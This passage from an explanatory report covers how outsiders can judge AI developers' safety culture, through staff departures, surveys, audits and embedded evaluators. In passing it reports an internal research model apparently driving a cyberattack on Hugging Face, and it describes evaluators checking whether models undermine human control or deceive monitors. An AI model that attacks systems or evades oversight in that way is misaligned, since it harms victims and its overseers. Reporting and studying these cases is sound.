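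A letter accusing a company of breaking its safety rules is much more informative if the people who signed it worked on the relevant tests. Ten signatures from the testing team should count for more than 200 from people who read about the dispute in the company chat. But even those ten may amount to only one piece of evidence if nine of the signatories learned what happened from the tenth.

### How many departures are too many?

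News reports often mention that several safety researchers have left a company, but people change jobs for many reasons. A count of departures means little without the size of the team and the normal rate of turnover.

In this invented example, about 15% of researchers across the industry change jobs each year.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers at the start of the year | 200 | 30 |
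| Departures in the year | 20 | 9 |
| Share who left | 10% | 30% |
| Departures expected at normal turnover | 30 | 4.5 |

Developer A would get more bad headlines, though it kept more of its safety researchers than the average company would have. If each researcher at Developer B decided independently, chance alone would produce nine or more departures only about 3% of the time. But their decisions may have been linked. If one of the nine founded a start-up and hired four of the others, those five departures should count as one decision, which makes five separate decisions to leave B instead of nine.

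Assessors can also compare the departure rates of safety researchers and other researchers at the same company. If 30% of all researchers at B left, the cause was probably something that affected everyone, such as low pay or a competitor's hiring campaign. If only 12% of the others left, an assessor should ask what was different about working on safety. Outsiders can rarely calculate these rates, because the company would have to publish how many people work on safety and define that group the same way when it reorganises its teams.

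What people say when they leave can be more useful than how many leave. A researcher who announces that she has "lost confidence in the leadership" may be describing a serious failure or a quarrel over resources. If she writes that her team had four days in March to run tests that normally take three weeks, the company can confirm or deny it, and other members of the team can correct her. Even then, what she saw in March may be a poor guide to the company's practices a year later.

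### The warnings before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Even where employees are free to speak, managers may not follow their recommendations. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, before killing herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

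According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and an automated system flagged her posts for human review. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the police, and management decided against it. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI has confirmed it considered contacting the Canadian police. A spokesperson said the activity did not meet the company's threshold, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

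News outlets retold the Journal's story differently. Futurism writes that sources at the company had recommended warning the police, that leaders overruled them, and that OpenAI's spokesperson didn't dispute this. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) reports that the employees debated whether to warn the police and decided against it themselves, which would mean that leaders didn't overrule them. Counting the outlets that support each version won't show which is right, because they all rely on the same original article.

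If managers did overrule their staff, the case shows why an assessor should check separately whether staff can raise concerns and whether managers act on them. Raising the concern seems to have worked well, since the system flagged the posts, employees took them seriously and their recommendation reached managers who could act on it. The allegation is about what those managers then decided. A survey that asked OpenAI's staff only whether they could raise safety concerns without fear might have produced excellent results that month, even if the allegation is true.

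OpenAI banned the account, so managers did not ignore the concern completely. Whether they should have called the police depends on what they could have known in June 2025, including how many users describe similar violence and how few of them ever hurt anyone. A low threshold for calling the police would send officers to the homes of harmless users, such as people writing crime novels. Hindsight makes the right decision look more obvious than it was, as it does with the security alert that OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed before the Hugging Face breach.

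What happened to the disagreement afterwards would be more revealing. If a dozen people had argued over a case for which the rule seemed inadequate, a company with a good safety culture might have recorded their reasons and reconsidered the rule in the eight months before the shooting. The changes reported so far came later. DW reports that Canadian officials summoned OpenAI's safety team after the attack and warned of regulation, and that the company then said it would tighten its safety measures and had set up a direct channel to the police. These changes are useful, but a company with a poor safety culture would probably have made them too under that pressure.

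OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April and acknowledged the community's loss, but his apology doesn't establish who made the decision or why. The family of a seriously injured girl has sued, and if the case goes far enough, the court may obtain records that show whether managers rejected their employees' advice.

### What can a staff survey predict?

A survey can reach employees who would never sign a letter or talk to a journalist. Research in other industries offers some evidence that their answers may help predict future safety. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, pooled studies of personality, attitudes and working conditions. Of the factors they examined, group safety climate had the strongest link to accidents and injuries. Group climate is the view a team shares, rather than one person's opinion, so an AI developer that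 surveys its staff should report the results by team.

Many of those studies measured climate and accidents at the same time, so they can't show which came first. Beus and colleagues looked at each order separately and found a correlation of −0.24 between climate and later injuries, slightly weaker than the −0.29 between injuries and later climate.

A correlation of −0.24 is real but weak. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 58% of workplaces with a better-than-median climate will later have fewer injuries than the median, compared with 42% of the others. The survey's predictions are therefore useful across hundreds of workplaces but unreliable for any one of them, and an assessor of AI developers has only a few developers to compare.

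Some questions predict injuries better than others.

| What the survey measured | Results pooled | Correlation with later injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Management's commitment to safety | 10 | −0.30 |
| Safety reporting | 3 | −0.30 |
| Overall safety climate | 11 | −0.24 |
| Management's safety practices | 6 | −0.09 |
| Safety procedures | 4 | +0.19 |
| Safety communication | 4 | +0.19 |

A negative number means that better answers went with fewer injuries. The two positive numbers come from only four results each and could easily be due to chance. The figure for safety reporting is encouraging for measuring reporting culture, but it comes from only three results. Management's commitment is the safest measure to rely on. Beus and colleagues estimated that its true correlation with later injuries is between −0.41 and −0.18 in most settings. For overall climate, the range is −0.65 to +0.18, so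 in some workplaces a better climate may not predict fewer injuries.

The studies of safety climate and later injuries tracked injuries for about nine months on average, and the link was weaker in studies with longer follow-up. An AI developer can replace its main model, reorganise its safety team and change its release rules in that time, so a survey from last year may be well out of date.

Injuries are also a poor guide to disasters, and the evidence that surveys can predict disasters is much weaker than the evidence that they can predict injuries. Most offshore petroleum companies in Australia survey their staff's perceptions of safety. The industry's regulator, NOPSEMA, warned them in *Human Factors* (2020) that such surveys do not measure safety culture and that scores do not reliably predict safety outcomes, "particularly major accident events". It accepted that surveys can contribute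 to a broader analysis.

A Norwegian case illustrates the regulator's point. In 2003 researchers surveyed safety culture on Statoil's Snorre Alpha oil and gas platform. The next year Statoil lost control of a well there, and gas blew out from the seabed. In *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) blame the absorption of safety-critical work into a culture of improving business performance, and credit the crew's imagination with preventing a disaster. In *Assessing Safety Culture*, Antonsen compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout and found that they did not match it, as with the Dutch helicopter squadron.

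The comparison has the same weaknesses as the Dutch one, because it covers a single accident and the investigators knew about the accident when they described the culture. But a simpler explanation for the mismatch is that investigators can ask new questions when an answer surprises them, which a fixed questionnaire doesn't allow.

Interviews share some of that advantage. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) describes an assessment of Norway's national rail administration in which questionnaires and interviews gave different results. Rolfsen concluded that questionnaires alone are not enough. He worked for a consultancy, which might benefit from selling longer assessments, but his conclusion fits the evidence from Snorre Alpha.

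These findings make the Future of Life Institute's 70% benchmark look too simple. At a developer with 4,000 employees, 72% could agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and the 1,120 who don't could include all 100 people who test the company's models for dangerous abilities. Low response rates also make survey results uncertain. If only half the staff answer and 80% of those agree, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and frightened employees may be the least likely to answer.

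Departures can even lift a company above the threshold. Suppose 65 of a team's 100 members agree with the statement and 35 don't, and 15 of the 35 then leave. The share who agree rises from 65% to 76%, even though nobody has become less afraid.

The Summer 2026 index cites no staff survey for any of its nine companies, so the reviewers had nothing to compare with the benchmark. An independent survey of a leading AI developer's employees about safety may exist outside the index. Such a survey would be useful even though its predictions would be weak. It should ask whether managers acted on the last concern an employee raised, or explained why not, and whether the employee felt free to raise it. The company would also need to let the surveyor publish the response rate and the safety teams' results, even if they are embarrassing.

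## What does access inside the company add, and can the auditor be independent?

An audit is an assessment against stated criteria that uses non-public information, such as internal records and staff interviews. But the developer has to give the auditor access, so it can influence what the auditor examines and what the public learns.

### What an AI audit would examine

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of audits for the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Auditors would check whether a company's safety claims are true, and whether its systems and practices meet its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft and sabotage, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

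Under this proposal, auditors would judge the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can be misleading about the rest. If auditors had examined GPT-5.6 Sol with its usual safeguards in June 2026 and found it well controlled, they would have learned little about the internal research model that led the Hugging Face breach a month later. A company may also protect its public product well but keep the model itself on poorly protected servers. And a finding can go out of date within days if the company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool.

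Auditors would therefore study a company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance. Hardware matters because unexplained use of computing power could mean the company has trained a model the auditors don't know about. Governance includes who decides on a release, how the company responds to incidents, and its safety culture. Brundage and colleagues value evidence about governance partly because it helps auditors decide how far to trust everything else. For example, if auditors learn from interviews that a team habitually cuts corners, they have a reason to rerun that team's tests instead of relying on its reports.

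Several of the paper's authors work for organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI models and could gain work if audits became standard. However, the paper's rules on independence would also restrict these organisations.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit justifies. They range from AAL-1, where auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust, to AAL-4, where auditors try to rule out deception even by a company that would use any opportunity to cheat.

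| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | Work on the organisation | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model, and limited internal information about it | Read documents and interview key staff about who reports to whom | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything hidden on purpose |
| AAL-2 | At least several months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's workings, decision records, past incidents and staff in several departments | Compare how people make decisions with what the policy says | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
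| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Review major decisions as they happen, and assess safety culture across departments | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Use several independent teams, and pay rewards to whistleblowers | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

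The costs are rough estimates. When the researchers wrote the paper, they thought AAL-1 audits were already possible and AAL-2 audits would become possible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 needed more research and might become possible in 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Each level would have given an auditor different access to OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests shortly before the Hugging Face breach. An AAL-1 auditor might have seen only the written rules on pausing tests. An AAL-2 auditor could have asked for the record of the decision and interviewed the people who made it, and an AAL-3 auditor could have followed the discussion as it happened. Managers may take more care when an auditor is watching, which would be good for safety but would make their usual habits harder to judge,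 at least until they got used to the auditor.

The scheme doesn't include a full assessment of safety culture until AAL-3, which seems too late. Auditors can find out whether managers listen to staff without the complete model access they need to rule out some kinds of technical deception. The Columbia board learned a great deal about NASA's culture within months, mainly from documents and interviews, which an AAL-2 auditor would also have.

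### Testing a model is a narrower job

The outside experts that the Frontier Model Forum describes only check, challenge or supplement a developer's tests of its models and safeguards. Suppose a developer reports that its model is not quite able to help someone make a biological weapon. One of these experts might rerun the test and find a scoring error, or notice that the questions measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the skills a weapon-maker would lack. The auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would also ask whether the company had discarded an earlier, worse result, how long managers gave the team to run the test, and whether the company was already using a more capable version internally.

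Assessing only the model has some advantages. Another expert can repeat a test, while two auditors might interview the same staff and reach different conclusions about the culture. A repeated test can also catch a dangerous mistake in a company with excellent habits. But assessors who look only at the model can't tell whether a good result reflects careful work or luck. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes researchers who doubt that current tests predict how models behave outside the tests. If they're right, a company's behavior when the tests leave it uncertain matters even more.

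### Has an audit assessed culture yet?

No published audit of a leading AI developer appears to have focused on safety culture. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field at the end of 2025 and found that assessors concentrated on models and paid comparatively little attention to governance or culture. OpenAI's account of its external testing fits this description. For GPT-5, outside teams tested properties of the model, such as deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work.

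The deeper reviews published in 2026 are also about risks from models. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe if its models automated research and development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to assessing the companies themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, so it could assess the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies. Neither review was meant to judge culture, though an assessor could learn something about it from such work.

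In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their offices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give them access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would match it. Later that month, both companies and four others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* notes that the one-page accord did not specify how evaluators should conduct these reviews.

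Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published a month later, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

| Evaluator and host | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and practices | Six researchers with company laptops, office space and tools like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information |
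| SecureBio at Anthropic | Carry out narrow reviews | Less than METR has | Needs Anthropic's permission to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models try to undermine human control | Six people for four months, with training data and selected models | OpenAI selects which employees they may speak to |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and records from that run | Covers only one run at first |
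| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models for six weeks, with selected tests and records | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study models' inner workings during training | Researchers based at OpenAI | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The details of Anthropic's arrangements come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. METR's work at Anthropic is the most likely to reveal something about culture, because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. An evaluator who spends months in the office may hear things that nobody would write in a report.

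OpenAI's arrangements are much more limited. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that embedded evaluators could observe training, speak to staff and investigate the decisions behind a model's behaviour. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, and Transluce's description supports him. OpenAI says the pilots meet its commitments under the White House accord, which are less demanding than Altman's pledge. Transluce expects a more complete assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

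ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes assessments at OpenAI, but none of them is designed to test the California attorney general's accusation about the company's culture.

### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, which both collapsed in accounting scandals despite having professional auditors. They blame the fact that auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. That explanation doesn't fit Enron well, because its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the largest accounting firms in the world. But even at a large firm, a client can be very important to the partners who handle its account.

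In other professions, an auditor's independence typically comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An organisation that charged $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would need total fees of $10 million to stay within a 10% limit, or about $6.7 million for 15%. If it charged $4 million a year for an AAL-3 audit, it would need about $27–40 million. A small evaluator could meet these limits only by taking on many other clients, and there are few developers of advanced AI. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

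Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, shows why a limit on fees isn't enough. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but Accenture is so large that the fee is unlikely to matter much to it. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies already run a joint business group, so a harsh report could damage a commercial relationship worth far more than the audit. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

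Unpaid evaluators can still depend on the developer. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and office space. METR also took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Yet Reuters reports that METR and Redwood said they took into account the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents when drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings, but their account shows that an evaluator may soften a report to protect future access even when no money is involved.

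A developer may also want to buy its evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But an evaluator that might later accept such an offer would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

Staff moving between auditors and developers causes a similar problem, because an auditor who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to criticise it. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods before people move in either direction, and they would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. But many of the best-qualified people have worked for AI companies and still hold shares, which they may find hard to sell while the companies are private. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues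 would let recent employees do specific technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such ties. OpenAI's protocols also cover cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts.

The strongest remedy is for someone other than the company to choose and pay the auditor. AAL-3 requires payment from a source other than the company, and Anthropic is working with METR, a non-profit. But in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asked who would fund evaluators' work. Donors could, but they have their own views about AI, and an evaluator that depends on one donor may not want to disappoint it.

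### Who chooses the evidence?

Auditors learn less from inside access if the company decides what they see. Suppose a developer made 200 release decisions in a year and skipped a required safety review in 10 of them. Auditors who picked 20 decisions at random would have a 66% chance of finding at least one skipped review, and with 60 decisions the chance would rise to 97%. If the company picked the 20 decisions, it could easily choose 20 with no skipped reviews. Brundage and colleagues include random sampling among their safeguards for the highest levels of assurance, but it seems easy enough to use at every level. The auditors would also need to check that the company's list of decisions was complete.

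OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Publishing this should make an unreasonable refusal embarrassing, but readers won't know about evidence that Transluce had no reason to ask for. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

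Restrictions on interviews matter most when an auditor is judging culture. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides who is authorised to speak to Apollo. In a social media post that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo said it can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way.

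The rule makes sense for technical facts, since an employee may misremember how a test worked and Apollo can check the records. It works badly for testimony about managers. If three engineers told Apollo that their manager had discouraged them from reporting a problem, there might be no record of the conversation, and OpenAI would have to confirm an accusation against itself before Apollo could publish it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it would be hard to explain this fully without revealing the accusation.

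Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed this. We can't tell from the public evidence who is right, because an employee could share information that evaluators need and still break a reasonable rule. But Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators would learn less from interviews, even if the dismissals were justified. An evaluator assessing OpenAI should ask what the rules allowed, whether OpenAI had enforced them in the same way before, and whether staff now know what they may say.

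### Who decides what the public learns?

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them editorial independence. But Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened. Anthropic told Reuters that the claim did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that it only redacted confidential information.

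Anthropic has now given up the right to block METR's publications. It can ask METR to remove customer data, details of model architecture and information protected by attorney-client privilege, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. A company's lawyers often lead the internal inquiry after a serious incident, so privilege could cover some of the interviews with managers that reveal the most about the company's culture.

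OpenAI's terms with Transluce include a more serious restriction. Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. If a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack misbehaved during the pilot, Transluce could tell the committee but couldn't publish its results, and the public would have to trust that the committee had acted on them.

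Evaluators can reduce the damage by being open about their limits. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo Research's right to explain its working conditions as an essential part of its agreement. Apollo has also said that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's risk argument, with an appendix explaining the differences, so readers can see how its opinion changed after Anthropic planned revisions. These practices help readers judge how much the developer influenced the result, but they don't make an evaluator independent.

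### The security case for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to restrict what outsiders can see. Brundage and colleagues point out that thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Someone who stole a model could run it without any of the developer's safeguards. According to Reuters, the companies also worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors, and have discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

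Both precautions would make audits worse. An engineer is unlikely to criticise her manager while another employee is listening. An evaluator that could work for only one developer at a time would struggle to keep that client below a limit of 10% or 15% of its income, or to notice that one company's safety measures were much weaker than another's.

Other industries protect secrets in less harmful ways. When one company considers buying another, a separate "clean team" can examine confidential records without passing them to people who would benefit from them. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises and equipment, and each could see only the material needed for one task. This costs more and makes it harder for anyone to see the whole company. Software that lets outsiders test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets could eventually help. But the trials that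 Brundage and colleagues describe, involving Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

Security is a strong reason to withhold model weights, architecture and details of how to make weapons, but a much weaker reason to withhold most evidence about safety culture. A competitor would gain little from learning that a safety team asked for three weeks of testing and got four days. If a company withholds that kind of information on security grounds, an assessor should ask what harm releasing it would do.

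### Who would check the auditors?

After the Enron scandal, the United States created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, set their standards and punish bad work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could prevent developers from seeking out a lenient auditor, but it would need funding, government backing and experts who don't already work for the developers or their auditors.

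Neither the White House accord nor California's SB 53 provides this. The evaluators' open letter sets out minimum conditions, including control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, but no developer has to accept its terms.

Auditors also need agreed criteria, which Brundage and colleagues say do not yet exist in enough detail. Measure 8.3 of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for a "healthy risk culture", but two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company has one. They would agree much more readily on whether everyone who formally objected to a release in the past year received a written answer, and whether any of them lost a bonus or a job within six months.

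## How much should one assessment change a reader's mind?

xAI fell from fourth place in the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index to seventh in the next edition, in July 2026. The evidence that its safety culture became much worse between the two editions is weak. Seven questions help to show why, and they apply to any assessment.

| Question | Answer for xAI's fall |
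|---|---|
| What exactly does the assessor claim? | xAI's average grade over six domains fell from 1.17 to 0.65, and three companies overtook it |
| When did the evidence end? | 8 November 2025 for the Winter 2025 edition, 3 June 2026 for the Summer 2026 edition |
| Where did each finding first appear? | Mostly in company documents, survey answers and news reports |
| What access did the assessor have, and who paid? | Public evidence and a voluntary survey, gathered by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk |
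| What did the developer reply? | xAI made two public statements about the images its Grok chatbot produced, which were part of the evidence |
| What would have produced the opposite verdict? | A score above 1.32, Meta's new score, would have kept xAI in fourth place |
| Would another assessor give the same grade? | Nobody outside can tell, because the reviewers' individual grades are confidential |

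The answer to the first question matters because a claim about an average grade is not a claim about culture. Readers can use the sixth question to identify assessors who would have condemned the company whatever it did. If a critic treats a disclosed incident as proof of carelessness and a clean record as proof of concealment, we learn nothing about the company from the critic's verdict.

### Validity and agreement

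Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it claims to measure. Beus and colleagues found that safety climate questionnaires fell short on this when they asked how dangerous the job was, which doesn't reflect the employer's attitude. The AI Safety Index has similar problems. One of its reviewers told the Future of Life Institute that the current-harms domain is "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The Winter 2025 edition includes another reviewer's warning that the benchmarks in this domain are narrow and that companies sometimes game them.

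Comparing an assessment with a different kind of measurement can help show what the assessment captures. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reports how much it would cost an attacker to make four models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while breaking those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each.

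Anthropic and OpenAI also lead the index, but two companies picked at random from four would match the index's top two one time in six. Google DeepMind's index score was three times xAI's, yet both companies' models failed FAR.AI's test. These results don't contradict each other, because the index covers many things besides the strength of a model's safeguards. FAR.AI's test is useful evidence about Grok, but a reader shouldn't count it as a second opinion on xAI's culture.

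Agreement between raters is a separate requirement. Two people who counted the pages in a company's safety framework would agree perfectly without measuring anything about its culture. But if two careful people can't agree on a grade, the grade partly depends on who happened to award it. When Wang and colleagues scored companies' promises to the White House, their two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the scores. That sounds high, but each score could only be 0 or 1. If both scorers had awarded 1s at random 53% of the time, the average in the final results, they would still have agreed on about half. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

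(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

The scorers therefore achieved about half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

Nobody outside the institute can calculate this for the index, but an invented example shows how large the uncertainty could be. The Winter 2025 edition required at least three reviewers for each domain. Suppose each domain had exactly three, and a typical reviewer's grade was a full letter, or one point, away from what a very large panel would have given. If those errors were unrelated, the typical error in a company's overall score across the six domains would be 1/√(3 × 6), or about 0.24 points. xAI, in fourth place, scored only 0.19 points higher than Alibaba Cloud, in eighth.

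### How much is one piece of evidence worth?

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer has a strong reporting culture, and the developer then discloses an incident that no outsider had noticed. The reader estimates that the probability of such a disclosure is 0.6 for a developer with a strong reporting culture and 0.2 for any other developer. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3, so the odds that the developer has a strong reporting culture rise from 1:1 to 3:1, which is a probability of 75%.

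Among 100 developers with a strong reporting culture and 100 without one, 60 of the first group and 20 of the second would disclose the incident. Of the 80 that would disclose it, 60 have a strong reporting culture, which is again 75%.

Over the following year, no further incidents at the developer become known. The reader gives this a probability of 0.3 if the reporting culture is strong and 0.4 if it isn't, because poor monitoring and secrecy also keep incidents out of the public record. The likelihood ratio is 0.75, so if the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds of a strong culture become 3 × 0.75 = 2.25 to 1. This lowers the reader's probability from 75% to 69%.

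Independence here means that, among developers with equally good reporting cultures, those that disclosed the first incident are as likely as the others to report no incidents in the following year. That would be false if the first disclosure led to hostile headlines and managers told staff not to disclose the next incident.

The result also depends on the reader's initial estimate. With the same likelihood ratio, a reader who initially gave the developer only a 20% chance of having a strong reporting culture would move to 43% after the first disclosure. Two readers can therefore agree on how strong the evidence from an assessment is and still disagree on how likely the developer is to have a strong reporting culture.

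### When three reports count once

Suppose the reader learns of the disclosure from three news reports and multiplies the odds by 3 for each one, reaching 27:1, or a probability of 96%. If two of the outlets only repeated the first one's story, they would have done so whether or not the developer had a strong reporting culture. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 75%. A second report should get some weight of its own if its journalist interviewed another employee or saw the incident log.

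Several outlets can report the same assessment, as coverage of the Summer 2026 index shows. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) introduces a radio interview with an Axios correspondent about the index. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, repeats the grades and quotes the institute's president from Axios. A reader who found the WBUR, Axios and Seoul Shinmun coverage would still have only one assessment of xAI.

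NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story from the news agency AFP, includes some original reporting. AFP spoke to the institute's president and asked Mistral about coming last. Mistral replied that the index's framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models. This is new evidence about Mistral's position, but not about xAI, since the story includes no reply from that company. The story also puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of their places in the index. A reader could catch this mistake by checking the index, but not by comparing copies of the AFP story, which would all repeat it.

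### Necessary evidence and nearly sufficient evidence

Researchers who study single historical events often use process tracing, in which they test an explanation by looking for evidence of the steps that should have led to the event. They distinguish four kinds of test by how much a result should change their minds. The table applies these tests to the claim that a developer has a strong reporting culture, again with invented probabilities and even starting odds.

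| Test and example | Probability if the culture is strong | Probability if not | Reader's estimate if the evidence exists | Reader's estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test: staff have some way to report concerns | 0.99 | 0.70 | 59% | 3% |
| Smoking gun: managers delayed a launch because a junior tester objected | 0.20 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |
| Straw in the wind: no incidents became known this year | 0.30 | 0.40 | 43% | 54% |
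| Doubly decisive: managers answered nearly every concern in a random sample, and nobody suffered for raising one | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% | 5% |

A strong reporting culture needs, or nearly always needs, a way to report concerns, but many companies with a poor culture have one too. Delaying a launch because a junior tester raised a concern is nearly sufficient evidence of a strong culture, but the absence of such a delay means little, because a good company may never have faced that choice. Scorecards mostly contain hoop tests, which check for necessary conditions, because assessors can find policies and reporting channels in public documents. Assessors usually need access to internal records to find smoking guns, which are sufficient but not necessary, or doubly decisive evidence, which is both.

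A hoop test fails only if the assessor establishes that the evidence doesn't exist. If outsiders find no reporting channel on a company's website, the company may still have one that it hasn't published. The 3% in the table would then be far too low.

### Are invented probabilities worth using?

Critics of this method object that a figure such as 69% looks like a measurement, although nobody has measured how often developers with a strong reporting culture disclose incidents. Someone who already distrusts a company can also choose inputs that make it look bad, then present the result as a calculation.

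The objection is right about the final figure. If the reader estimates the chance of disclosure at 0.4 to 0.8 for a strong reporting culture and 0.1 to 0.4 otherwise, the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 8. The reader would then end up between 50% and 89%, so reporting 75% without that range would be misleading.

Some conclusions hold across a wide range of inputs. For a year without known incidents, a likelihood ratio of 0.75 moves the reader from 50% to 43%, and a ratio of 1.3 moves them to 57%. Whichever ratio is right, a quiet year deserves little weight. Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesswork. A journalist who writes that a clean record "suggests" a careful company also assumes that careful companies are more likely to have clean records, but readers can't see or dispute that assumption.

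The method is most useful for finding out which assumption two people disagree about. It's harder to abuse if readers write down their probabilities before they see the evidence and publish the inputs along with the result.

### Why did xAI fall?

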